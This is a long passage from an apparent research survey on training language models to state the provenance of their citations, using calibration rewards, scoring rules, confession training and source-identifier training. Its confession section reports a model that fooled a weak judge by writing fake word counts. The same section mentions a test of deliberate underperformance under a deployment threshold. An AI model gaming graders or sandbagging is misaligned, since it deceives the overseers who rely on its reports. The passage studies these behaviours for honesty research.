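Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2, which reduced wrong answers by 15.7 percentage points and right answers by only 2.3. Whether it is the best setting depends on how serious a mistake is. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, γ = 0.2 scores 0.25 per question, while γ = 1 and the fixed reward of 0.6 both score about 0.30. The adjusted reward's clearest advantage is that it avoided the collapse when the agent started from scratch.

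The agent declines by reporting "not enough information", which describes what it found rather than what it remembers. It also earned points for citing passages that support its answer, as models do in *DR Tulu* (2025), but those passages are in its context window. A model trained with an abstention reward could learn when to withhold a reference without learning to say where the references it does give came from.

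### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A more informative approach is to have the model state a probability and reward it for accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a reward for stated probabilities that is highest on average when they match the speaker's actual beliefs. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined such a rule with the usual reward for right answers. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, gives each answer the score

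*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, but with 10% confidence it scores only −0.01. A model that honestly states its probability *p* earns *p*² on average, so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

The separate reward for being right discourages a model from deliberately writing false references. If the score were only −(*q* − *c*)², a model could always get the maximum of 0 by writing a reference it knew to be false and stating 0% confidence. With the full formula, this still scores 0, but an honest reference with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average.

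Some proper scoring rules don't prevent the trick even with that extra reward. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, the honest 50% reference would earn about −0.19, so the false one would earn more. Che and colleagues add that even the squared version gives little incentive to improve when *p* is close to zero, and recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration.

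Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with supporting paragraphs. For many of the questions, they first deleted some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer. A lower calibration error is better.

| Model | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
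| Rewarded only for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Also rewarded for calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The improvement on the training task is large, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model could do well on that task by detecting that a paragraph was missing, without judging its own memory. The other tasks, which include trivia questions answered from memory, are more relevant to references. On those tasks, the error halved but remained high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two incompatible answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also scoring a model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

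Developers can also have a model state its confidence instead of rewarding it for declining to answer. Che and colleagues suggest that models should always answer and report a confidence during training, and that developers should apply a confidence threshold only when people use the model. This avoided the collapse in their experiments, but they used a probe to read the confidence from the model's hidden states, so they haven't shown that a model can state it in words.

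Mohamadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewarding a model for declining to answer beat a version of the calibration method on maths whenever mistakes were penalised. Their model got most of the problems right. Rewards for declining may work well in that case but fail when a model is usually wrong, as often happens when it gives references from memory.

### Scoring a statement about a reference's origin

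The same idea extends to a provenance statement with three options. Suppose a model has written a reference and believes there is a 0.2 chance that it recalled it, a 0.3 chance that it inferred it and a 0.5 chance that it invented it. It reports a probability for each origin, and the developer scores the report as

*S* = 2*q*(true label) − Σ*q*²

where *q*(true label) is the probability it gave to the correct origin and Σ*q*² is the sum of the squares of all three probabilities. For the honest report, Σ*q*² is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.38. If the model did in fact invent the reference, it scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.62.

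| Reported chance of recalled, inferred, invented | Score if recalled | Score if inferred | Score if invented | Average, given the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (honest) | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| One third each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Certainly invented | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certainly recalled | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.6 |

In general, if the model's beliefs are *p*, its average score is

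Σ*p*² − Σ(*p* − *q*)²

The second term is zero for an honest report and grows with the distance between report and belief, so a false claim of certain recall draws a large penalty. But reporting one third for each option scores only 0.05 points lower than an honest report, so the score does little to discourage hedging when the model is unsure.

The first term also lets a model that chooses its own references score higher by choosing ones whose origin is obvious, because the term is largest when the model is certain of the origin. The model could cite only famous papers, or deliberately make up a reference and truthfully report having done so, which receives the full point. Developers would therefore have to reward the reference separately.

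### Grading honesty separately from the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two rewards. OpenAI instructed a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after answering, reporting whether its answer had followed each of its instructions and any doubts it had. Another model graded the confession only for honesty, and the grade did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task and admitted it could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for the admission.

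Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that it failed to confess must be higher, since it didn't break an instruction in every case. For example, if it broke one in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly every failure.

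Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that models learned to confess honestly because it was easier than lying. A model that has faked a word count can point to the sentence where it did so, and even a weak judge can then check it. If the judge would believe a lie half the time but accept an honest confession more often, honesty earns more reward on average. They say the judge therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule.

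This argument is much weaker for provenance. A model can't point to a missing memory as it can to a sentence of the wrong length. "I remember this paper" and "I pieced this together" are equally easy to write, and a judge without labels can't check either. Most of the failures OpenAI found occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake, and a model that gives an inferred citation may likewise be confused or not notice that it inferred it.

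Confession training seemed to make the model's reports worse in a test of deliberate underperformance, where the instructions said that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures that Barak and colleagues inspected, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit. A model could similarly admit that a reference might not exist without saying how it had produced the reference.

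Unlike an outside judge, a confessing model can draw on its own internal activity from when it wrote the answer. Barak and colleagues propose testing whether this helps by comparing confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's. As of January 2026, they hadn't done so.

### Training on examples of hedging

Developers can also train a model on example answers that decline or express doubt, instead of using a reward. The examples need to be labeled by what that particular model remembers, since labels based on another model would teach it to express doubt about things it remembers or confidence about things it doesn't. This method gives the model no score to game, but the model may learn only the wording of doubt or which topics it usually appears with.

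The results are uneven. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on example searches, of which 10%, 20% or 30% ended with the agent declining to answer. The trained agents declined 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of questions, so tripling the share barely changed the rate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that examples of declining can help if developers use them carefully before reinforcement learning. Such training can also make a model decline questions it could answer, as it did in Cheang and colleagues' experiment with Llama.

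Training on examples of hedging can also make a model less accurate. Damani and colleagues trained one model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before training it with calibration rewards. On unfamiliar tasks, its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a model trained only with the rewards, but its accuracy was also lower, at 43.8% compared with 50.9%.

*It's All Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from models trained on synthetic text that marks individual claims as confident or uncertain. The markers were informative in models above about 300 million parameters, where reasoning with mostly uncertain markers led to less accurate answers, but not in a model with 56 million parameters.

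Training models to be honest about one thing may also make them more honest about others. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), Li and others taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden goals they had been given. However, the models still needed to have the information they were admitting to.

### What existence checks can teach

All these methods could label references by checking whether the cited work exists. This would teach a model to estimate whether a work is real, which is useful, but it would not teach the model to tell whether it recalled the work. Suppose a model half-remembers one paper and guesses a generic title for another, and each has a 60% chance of existing. A proper scoring rule based on existence rewards the model for saying "60%" both times, so the model has no incentive to distinguish the two, even if its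 internal activity differs between them.

The checks also work better in some fields than in others. In Naboulsi's study, they returned "unverifiable" for legal citations almost a hundred times as often as for academic ones. If a developer counted the unverifiable citations as fabricated, a model could learn to doubt legal references in general. If the developer left them out, the model would get less training on law, and mostly on cases that are easy to find.

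### Training on what a model has seen

A few studies control what a model sees in training, so they can judge its answers by what it was exposed to instead of by what exists. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about them in several stages. They then trained it to answer questions such as "Which training stage is this alias from?" It was right about 80% of the time on aliases left out of this last round.

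This is the closest result to a trained provenance statement. The aliases were random, so their wording contained no clues, and the model had to use a trace left by ordinary training. The same internal direction separated aliases the model had seen from those it hadn't. However, the trace mainly reflected how recently the model had seen an alias. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, a probe's accuracy at telling the earliest stage from the latest fell from over 90% to about 63%.

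Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, separated exposure from correctness more directly. Suslov trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on made-up biographies and trained classifiers on its hidden states. One classifier predicted whether a question concerned people the model had seen, people it hadn't, or both. Its accuracy was about 70% to 75% for the first two groups but about 50% for mixed questions, which are the most like a reference with a remembered title and made-up authors.

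The classifiers made these predictions, not the model itself. Suslov also compared only the reliability predictions with those of a text-based classifier, so it isn't clear how well exposure could be predicted from the questions alone.

Other 2026 work trains models to label their sources in words. *GenProve* (2026) rewards a model for marking each sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference from a document, but the documents are in its context window. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind its answer. The model does about as well as outside classifiers, which is useful but doesn't meet the standard for introspection. None of this work trains a model to say whether it recalled, inferred or invented a reference.

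### A proposed training and test design

The following design is a proposal that nobody appears to have run. It extends the earlier coin-toss test, in which two models train on different random halves of a set of fictional references.

Researchers would create eight fictional research fields, each with its own authors, journals and conventions for titling papers. Some references would have titles too distinctive to guess, while others would follow their field's conventions so closely that a model could guess them. For each reference, the researchers would toss a coin to decide which of two otherwise identical models is trained on it, and choose at random how many times, from once to 64. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses a similar method with real papers, inserting some into the training of OLMo 2 up to 32 times.

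The insertions should be spread throughout base training. If they all came at the end, the models could learn to report what they had seen recently, as in the alias experiment. Sharing the run with other experiments, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, would reduce the cost.

| What the model writes | Seen in training | Guessable | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinctive reference, reproduced correctly | Yes | No | Recalled |
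| A reference that follows its field's habits | No | Yes | Inferred |
| A reference that follows its field's habits | Yes | Yes | Estimated from the other model |
| A reference on a topic that the training text never mentions | No | No | Invented |

The third row needs the same correction for guessing as the earlier estimate based on papers too new for a model to have seen. Suppose the model that saw a reference writes it correctly in 80% of attempts, and the model that didn't see it does so in 20%. The first model then recalls the reference in 75% of attempts and guesses it correctly in another 5%, so the label for a correct answer is 94% recalled and 6% inferred. The scoring rule can average the scores for the two origins in those proportions.

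In the next stage, each model would write references and then, in a separate output, report its three probabilities. As with confessions, the score for the report would not affect the reward for the reference, so the model would gain nothing by choosing references whose origin is obvious. Researchers would train the models to report on six of the fields. A comparison copy would get the same training, except that the label would be whether the reference exists. To determine this, researchers would use a fictional catalogue that lists every reference, including those the model never saw.

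The main test would use the two remaining fields, with different citation styles. Its most important cases are catalogued references that the model never saw but can guess. The copy trained on existence should tend to label these as remembered, while the other copy would label them as inferred if the provenance training worked. Comparing the two original models would also directly check memory, because their reports about the same reference should differ depending on which model saw it.

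A model's reports should also be more accurate than an outsider's predictions. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models' ratings of their familiarity with a writer predicted whether they could identify that writer's work, but one model's ratings also predicted another model's success. The ratings may have largely reflected the writer's fame. In the proposed test, each model would therefore also predict the other's labels, and a classifier would try to predict them from the text of the reference alone.

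Researchers would detect blanket hedging by comparing each model with a program that always reports the overall frequencies. If 20% of the references were recalled, 30% inferred and 50% invented, this program would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.38 on average without distinguishing between any of the references. A perfect score is 1, so a model that scored 0.60 would be about 35% of the way from the program's score to a perfect one. The researchers should also report how many correct references each model gives and how often it confidently claims the ones it recalled, because a model could otherwise appear honest by saying very little.

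The reports may still not be accurate enough to act on. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) calculate when a warning about a source's origin does more good than harm. If a missed case is *c* times as harmful as a false alarm, more than 1/(1 + *c*) of the warnings must be right. This means more than half if the two are equally harmful, and more than a quarter if a missed case is three times as harmful.

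The design could fail if seeing a source in training leaves too little trace for the model to report. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared two families of open models on sentences that one family had seen more often than the other, and found only a faint trace of the difference. Results should therefore be broken down by number of exposures. A model might reliably report references that it saw 64 times and do no better than chance on those it saw once.

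If the reports proved accurate on fictional fields, the next test would use real papers and an open model whose training text researchers can search. They would first ask about papers published after that text was collected. The model can't have recalled any of these, so every confident claim to remember one would be an error.

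## Training models to name the documents they learned from

Current models aren't designed to link their output to source data, as the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes. Developers could build in this link by attaching an identifier, such as a code or title, to every training document, then training the model to give the right identifier with each answer. The model could then name a source without searching for one.

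Models occasionally learn identifiers without such training. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a tool for studying the archives of the tobacco and chemical industries, built on Anthropic's Claude. In early work, Claude gave the archive code of a real letter from 1971 that wasn't among the documents it had been given. Akselrad and Proctor think Claude had memorised the code because people have written so much about those files. But when they tested Claude Sonnet 5 without supplying any documents, none of its responses contained a code that led to a document.

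### A corpus of invented people

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden et al., 2024) tested the idea on BioCite, a set of 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document combines a few facts about two to four people, such as where they work, studied or were born. Each fact appears in only one document, so every question has exactly one right source.

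One of these documents has eight sentences about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin. The model can learn from one of these sentences that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. The document's identifier is "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the first three letters of each surname in random order.

The researchers started with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it further on all the documents with their identifiers. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach it to cite. For "Where does Lora Johnston work?", the model learned to write "Microsoft Teams" followed by the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". The test used questions about the other half, whose identifiers the model had seen only in the documents. After the model answered a test question, software prompted it for an identifier and blocked any that didn't exist in the corpus.

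The model can get "joh" from the question about Lora Johnston, but not the other three parts. BioCite has 557 surnames, so each should occur in roughly 540 documents. A model that used only the surname would almost never pick the right document.

Early experiments failed because training software packs several short documents into one sequence to save computing time, and the model can normally attend to everything earlier in the sequence. The model therefore learned to predict a document's identifier partly from the text of unrelated documents. Khalifa and colleagues fixed this by blocking attention between documents.

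### Where to put the identifier

Khalifa and colleagues tried putting the identifier at the start of the document, at the end, and after every sentence. Only putting it after every sentence worked with ordinary answers. The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both the answer and the source right for about 42% of all the questions.

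Putting a single identifier at the end of each document worked poorly, probably because the model had learned to produce it after reading the whole document, and a test question gives it only one fact. The researchers got around this by having the model answer, write out the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. This produced reasonable citations with only one identifier per document, though the paper shows the result in a chart without an exact figure. Putting the identifier at the start also gave poor citations and made the answers much worse.

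Surname codes might still have made the task easier, so the researchers also tried random eight-digit numbers after every sentence. The model then named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. It answered 95.9% of questions correctly, more than with surnames. It therefore got both the answer and the document right for about 38% of questions, not far below the result with surnames. The model had evidently learned a link between facts and documents that didn't depend on names.

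The model also had to be trained on several versions of each document, three in most experiments, with the sentences in a different order in each. Without the reordered versions, citations for the test documents were much worse. Copying individual facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations, although a copied fact has more than one possible source.

To measure the cost to the model's general language ability, Khalifa and colleagues calculated its perplexity on Wikipedia text:

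perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token))

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *P*(token) is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose in every version, even without identifiers, because the biographies don't resemble ordinary text. It rose most when an identifier followed every sentence, which also made the training text about 80% longer. Putting one identifier at the end and having the model recite the document gave the best balance between citations and perplexity.

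### Real documents and their titles

BioCite's facts always appear in the same simple sentences, which makes them unusually easy to link to an identifier. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the method on about 392 million tokens of more varied text. Their corpus contained Wikipedia articles, web pages and arXiv papers, as well as fictional documents newer than the models' original training data.

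The researchers used titles as identifiers because models learned them much better than numbers. After training on the arXiv papers, a small Llama model that was shown a paper's text ranked the right title first 53.3% of the time. When the identifiers were numbers that reflected the papers' topics, it ranked the right one first only 2.0% of the time. Some of the titles' advantage comes from guessing, since the model picked the right title 9.7% of the time before this training.

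Huang and colleagues compared two ways of teaching models the titles. In passive indexing, the title follows each chunk of the document. Active indexing adds practice questions written by other language models. Some are about the contents of a named document, such as how a television series fits into the career described in "Jack Arnold (director)". Others require facts from several documents, and their answers include a title after each claim. The generated text was about seven times as long as the original corpus.

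Every model then learned to answer questions with citations. The table shows citation precision, the percentage of a model's citations that were right.

| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | arXiv papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, question training only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
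| Qwen2.5 7B, active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, active indexing | 40.9 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, active indexing | 31.7 | 30.7 | 39.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1, three examples in the prompt | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not tested |

The arXiv column is the most relevant to references, because its identifiers are the titles of real papers. Active indexing raised the smaller Qwen model's precision in that column by 30.2 percentage points over passive indexing, but two thirds of the citations were still wrong. Repeating the title after each fact had worked on BioCite but barely helped with the arXiv papers.

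GPT-4.1's scores of zero are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers used software to restrict the other models to titles in the corpus, but couldn't do this for GPT-4.1. A language model had also made up many of the web pages' titles, and GPT-4.1 had no access to those.

The columns also use different criteria for a correct citation. A citation to Wikipedia or a web page counted as correct if the document supported the claim, while a citation to a paper or a fictional document had to name the particular document the question was based on.

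Passive indexing failed mainly because the model couldn't use the titles it had memorised. Huang and colleagues showed this with Qwen models trained only on the fictional documents. When they ran more passes of passive training, the model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the document behind its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the model scored 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second. Practice material that only rephrased the facts helped less than material that also used the titles in questions and answers.

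Active indexing also did the least damage to the model's language ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.7 to 26.5 with active indexing, 32.2 with training on the fictional documents without titles, and 54.3 with passive indexing. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to about 50% in all three cases, so most of the harm seems to come from training on a narrow set of documents.

### Matching a topic to a title

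A model could name the right document by guessing a title that suits the question. Huang and colleagues tested this with the fictional documents by ranking all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to each question and its answer. The right title ranked 208th on average. The model's citation precision was 55.9% when the right title ranked near the top, and still 40.0% in the hardest group, where the right title's average rank was 761. The wording of the title therefore helps, but it can't explain most of the model's success.

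A model may still pass the test by learning what each document is about and naming the one on the right topic, without connecting the particular fact to it. Search systems already match questions to documents this way. *Computed, not Memorized* (2026) describes a model that learned to turn questions directly into document identifiers and picked the right one out of about 110,000 documents 69% of the time. It was trained only to match questions to identifiers, so it didn't have to learn the answers.

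Models that do answer questions show a similar gap. When Huang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on trivia questions, it answered 34.7% correctly but named the right Wikipedia article for 59.6%. They suggest that the model could often guess the article from the question's subject.

The gap was even wider in one test of *DebugLM*, which trains models to name the source of their training data. Its Llama model was trained on questions that each drew on one source, then tested on questions that combined two. The researchers sampled ten responses to each question and counted a success if both sources appeared somewhere among them, even if wrong ones did too. By this lenient measure, the model succeeded on 99.6% of the questions, but it answered only 30.1% of them correctly.

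A correct answer can also come with a source that merely fits the topic. Huang and colleagues asked a model when the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season took place. It gave the right date, 19 May, but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen". The date came from a fictional document called "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen", so the model had apparently remembered the fact and guessed the source.

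A better test would use two documents on the same topic. Researchers could toss a coin to decide which document contains a fact, train the model on both, and ask it for the source. A model that relied only on the topic would be right half the time. *DataDignity* (2026) uses a similar control to test outside programs that rank the possible sources of a model's answer. It includes decoy documents that cover the topic but omit the facts needed for the answer.

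### Facts with more than one source

Unlike the facts in BioCite, most real-world facts appear in many documents, as in the earlier example of detritivores. Any of those documents could be a useful citation, even if the model learned the fact from another.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang and colleagues checked one model's answers about the fictional documents and found that 7% cited a document that supported the answer but wasn't the one the question was based on. They had counted these citations as wrong. In another 6.2% of cases, the model cited the right document but gave a wrong answer.

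Their models had also learned a great deal before they were trained on any identifiers. Qwen's original training probably included much of Wikipedia and many of the arXiv papers, as well as other texts that discuss them. The later training attached titles to documents, but it couldn't establish where the model had first learned the facts in them. Only BioCite and the fictional documents cleanly test whether a model can name the document it learned something from.

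Influence tracing instead looks for the training documents that affected an answer. The most direct method is to retrain the model without a document and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document would take too much computation, so researchers usually estimate the effect from how each document would have changed the model's weights during training. *DebugLM* argues that these estimates still take a lot of computation for large models and can become unstable when training has several stages. The most influential documents may also be poor citations. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and others, which found that these documents don't always contain the fact in question, although influence and content matched more closely in larger models. And if fifty documents state the same fact, removing one may not change the answer, even though that document would be a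 good source. Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing brings the two approaches together because it trains the model on each fact alongside its source. But they didn't remove documents to see whether the answers changed, so their results don't show that a cited document caused the answer.

*Prototype Language Models* (2026) aims to make the influence of training data easier to trace by changing how the model works. Each prediction passes through components that researchers can link to that data. The paper leaves tracing whole documents to future work.

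Restricting a model to real document identifiers prevents fabricated citations, but it can make an inferred answer look recalled. In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, the model had to name a document even when it had guessed the answer, so an inferred answer would come with a real source. Developers could add a "no particular document" option and train the model to use it for facts that its training text never stated. The coin-toss design described earlier would supply suitable examples.

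### Larger corpora

Nobody seems to have trained a model to cite its sources at the scale of ordinary pretraining. The closest experiments add web addresses to the training text, but their purpose is to make models learn faster.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. Scrambled names worked just as well, which suggests that the benefit came from showing which documents belonged together. A website's name is too general for a citation. The training also didn't teach the model to produce the name, because predicting it wasn't part of the training objective.

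In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. In one version, the model learned to predict each document's full URL at the end of the document. That version averaged 46.8% on nine general tests, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training, so adding an identifier to every document seems to do little harm to general performance at this scale. They didn't test whether the model could name the URL behind a fact, and the results for passive indexing suggest that it would do badly.

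Active indexing would require much more training. OLMo's training text has 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly 12,000 times as many as the corpus in *Cite Pretrain*. At the same ratio of generated to original text, indexing all of it would take about 32 trillion tokens of practice material. That might not be enough, since citations of the fictional documents were still improving when the generated text reached 16 times the length of the originals. Khalifa and colleagues suggest attaching identifiers only to reliable sources, such as Wikipedia. For academic references, a developer could index only papers and books.

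The number of identifiers may be another limit. *DebugLM* worked with separate tags for 199 fictional authors, but according to the paper, it's unclear whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. Larger models may do better. In *Cite Pretrain*, citation precision on the fictional documents was 10.5% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 24.4% for the one with 7 billion, and 30.8% for the one with 14 billion.

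For now, a search tool is usually the better way to find a source. *MagTrace* (2026) tested a system that collects findings about magnetic materials from research papers. It scored citations on whether the cited paper exists, qualifies for the task and supports the claim. A model working from memory, with no special training in citation, scored 0.425, and a single search raised the score to 0.812.

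Models that have learned to cite from memory are most useful when search works badly. Huang and colleagues' model correctly answered 31.9% of questions about the fictional documents from memory. A system that relied on retrieved documents answered 62.2% correctly with a good search method, but 19.8% when most of the documents came from a poor one.

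## Citing retrieved documents, and whether the model used them

A model with a search tool can copy a title and link from a document in its context window instead of recalling them from training. But its answer may not have come from the document it cites. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model replies "Berlin [1]", where passage 1 is an encyclopedia entry naming Berlin as the capital. The citation is accurate and the passage supports the claim, but the model could almost certainly have answered without the passage and may not have used it.

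### How systems attach and score citations

Some systems have the model answer first and then search for documents that back the answer up. Others retrieve passages before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but still add the citations afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a citation added afterwards can't show how the model reached its answer. A model can also write the citations itself as it answers, usually as passage numbers, and these might reflect what it used, but they aren't guaranteed to.

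To score support, a program splits the answer into claims and uses a classifier or another language model to check whether the cited passage implies each one. Researchers measure citation recall, the share of claims that have a correct citation, as well as citation precision, because precision alone can mislead. Wallat and colleagues describe a model that was asked how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, spends in a coma. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to the answer, "three months".

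### A reward for supported claims

Developers can turn these scores into a training reward. *DR Tulu*, released in November 2025, describes an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and academic papers and then writes a long report. The model puts each claim inside a tag that contains the identifier of a retrieved snippet. A judge model gives each claim a support score *r* (1 for full support, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none) and a relevance score *p* (1 or 0), which combine into

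*f* = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*)

with *f* = 0 if both scores are 0. A claim without a citation gets *p* = 1, and its *r* is 0 if it needed a citation and 1 if it didn't. The reward for the whole report is

*R* = 0.6 × (average *f*) + 0.4 × *v*

where *v* is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet. Here is a made-up report with three claims.

| Claim | Citation | *r* | *p* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
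| A | A snippet that fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A snippet that partly supports it, and an identifier that matches nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | None, though it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average *f* is 0.56 and two of the three identifiers are valid, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.60. If the model then finds a snippet that fully supports claim C and cites it, the reward rises to 0.83, whether the model took the claim from the snippet or wrote it from memory and looked for support afterwards.

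Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of scientific literature reviews that also grades citations. The citation reward probably contributed little to this gain, because most of the reward came from detailed marking criteria for each question. When the developers split one training run into versions with and without the citation reward, the two performed about equally well. The developers note that a model can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, which their marking criteria can come to penalise. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model with a citation score that made up a fifth of the total reward.

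### A reward for finding the right paper

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took sentences from computer science papers, hid the citation in each, and rewarded a four-billion-parameter Qwen model for finding the missing paper in the Semantic Scholar index. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching or opening a result, and had to choose from the papers it found. It earned 1 point for choosing the cited paper and 0 otherwise.

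Training used only 350 sentences. The table shows averages over three runs on 299 sentences from 2025 papers, none of which cited a paper that had been a target in training.

| Model | Right paper appeared in the results | Chose it when it appeared | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

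Most of the gain came from better searching. The skill also carried over to biomedical papers, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. Without any special training, Google's Gemma 4 31B did best on the computer science sentences, at 72.0%. Taking the top search result for the passage's first eight significant words gave 35.5%.

These figures probably overstate how often the model would find an arbitrary citation, because the researchers kept only sentences for which a simple search listed the right paper among its top 20 results. The reward also counts every other suitable paper as wrong. It doesn't check whether the chosen paper supports the sentence, which Choi and colleagues leave to a separate stage.

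The task is to find a source for a sentence that someone has already written. This helps a writer who has lost a reference, but a model does much the same thing when it answers from memory and then looks for something to cite. This reward therefore makes a model better at finding sources without teaching it to report where its own claims came from.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

A model that can cite only documents it has retrieved can't name a paper that doesn't exist, which removes most of the failures that existence checks catch. Companies selling legal research tools have emphasized this in their marketing. For example, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

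In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three such tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. By this definition, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison. These versions date from May 2024, so current ones may do better.

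The errors show that an answer can be wrong even when its link works. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement about deadlines to the federal bankruptcy rules, which are real, but the paragraph it cited doesn't exist. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A passage from *Casey* would support the claim, so a check of whether the source supports the claim could pass an answer that is no longer good law.

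Magesh and colleagues suggest several causes. Search tools mostly match wording, so they may return a similar-sounding case from the wrong state or period. A model may also have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about its exceptions, and so answer from memory even when the retrieved passage describes an exception.

### Answering first and citing afterwards

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that seems to agree. They call a citation faithful only if the passage was among the retrieved documents, supports the claim, and influenced the model when it made the claim. A post-rationalised citation can still be correct. In the Berlin example, the reply looks the same whether or not the model used passage 1. Readers can see the problem only when the model cites a passage that doesn't support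 the claim, such as one that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

To look for this, they tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model for answering from documents. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. When the new answer contained the phrase, they checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it. It did in 12% of cases when the altered document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited.

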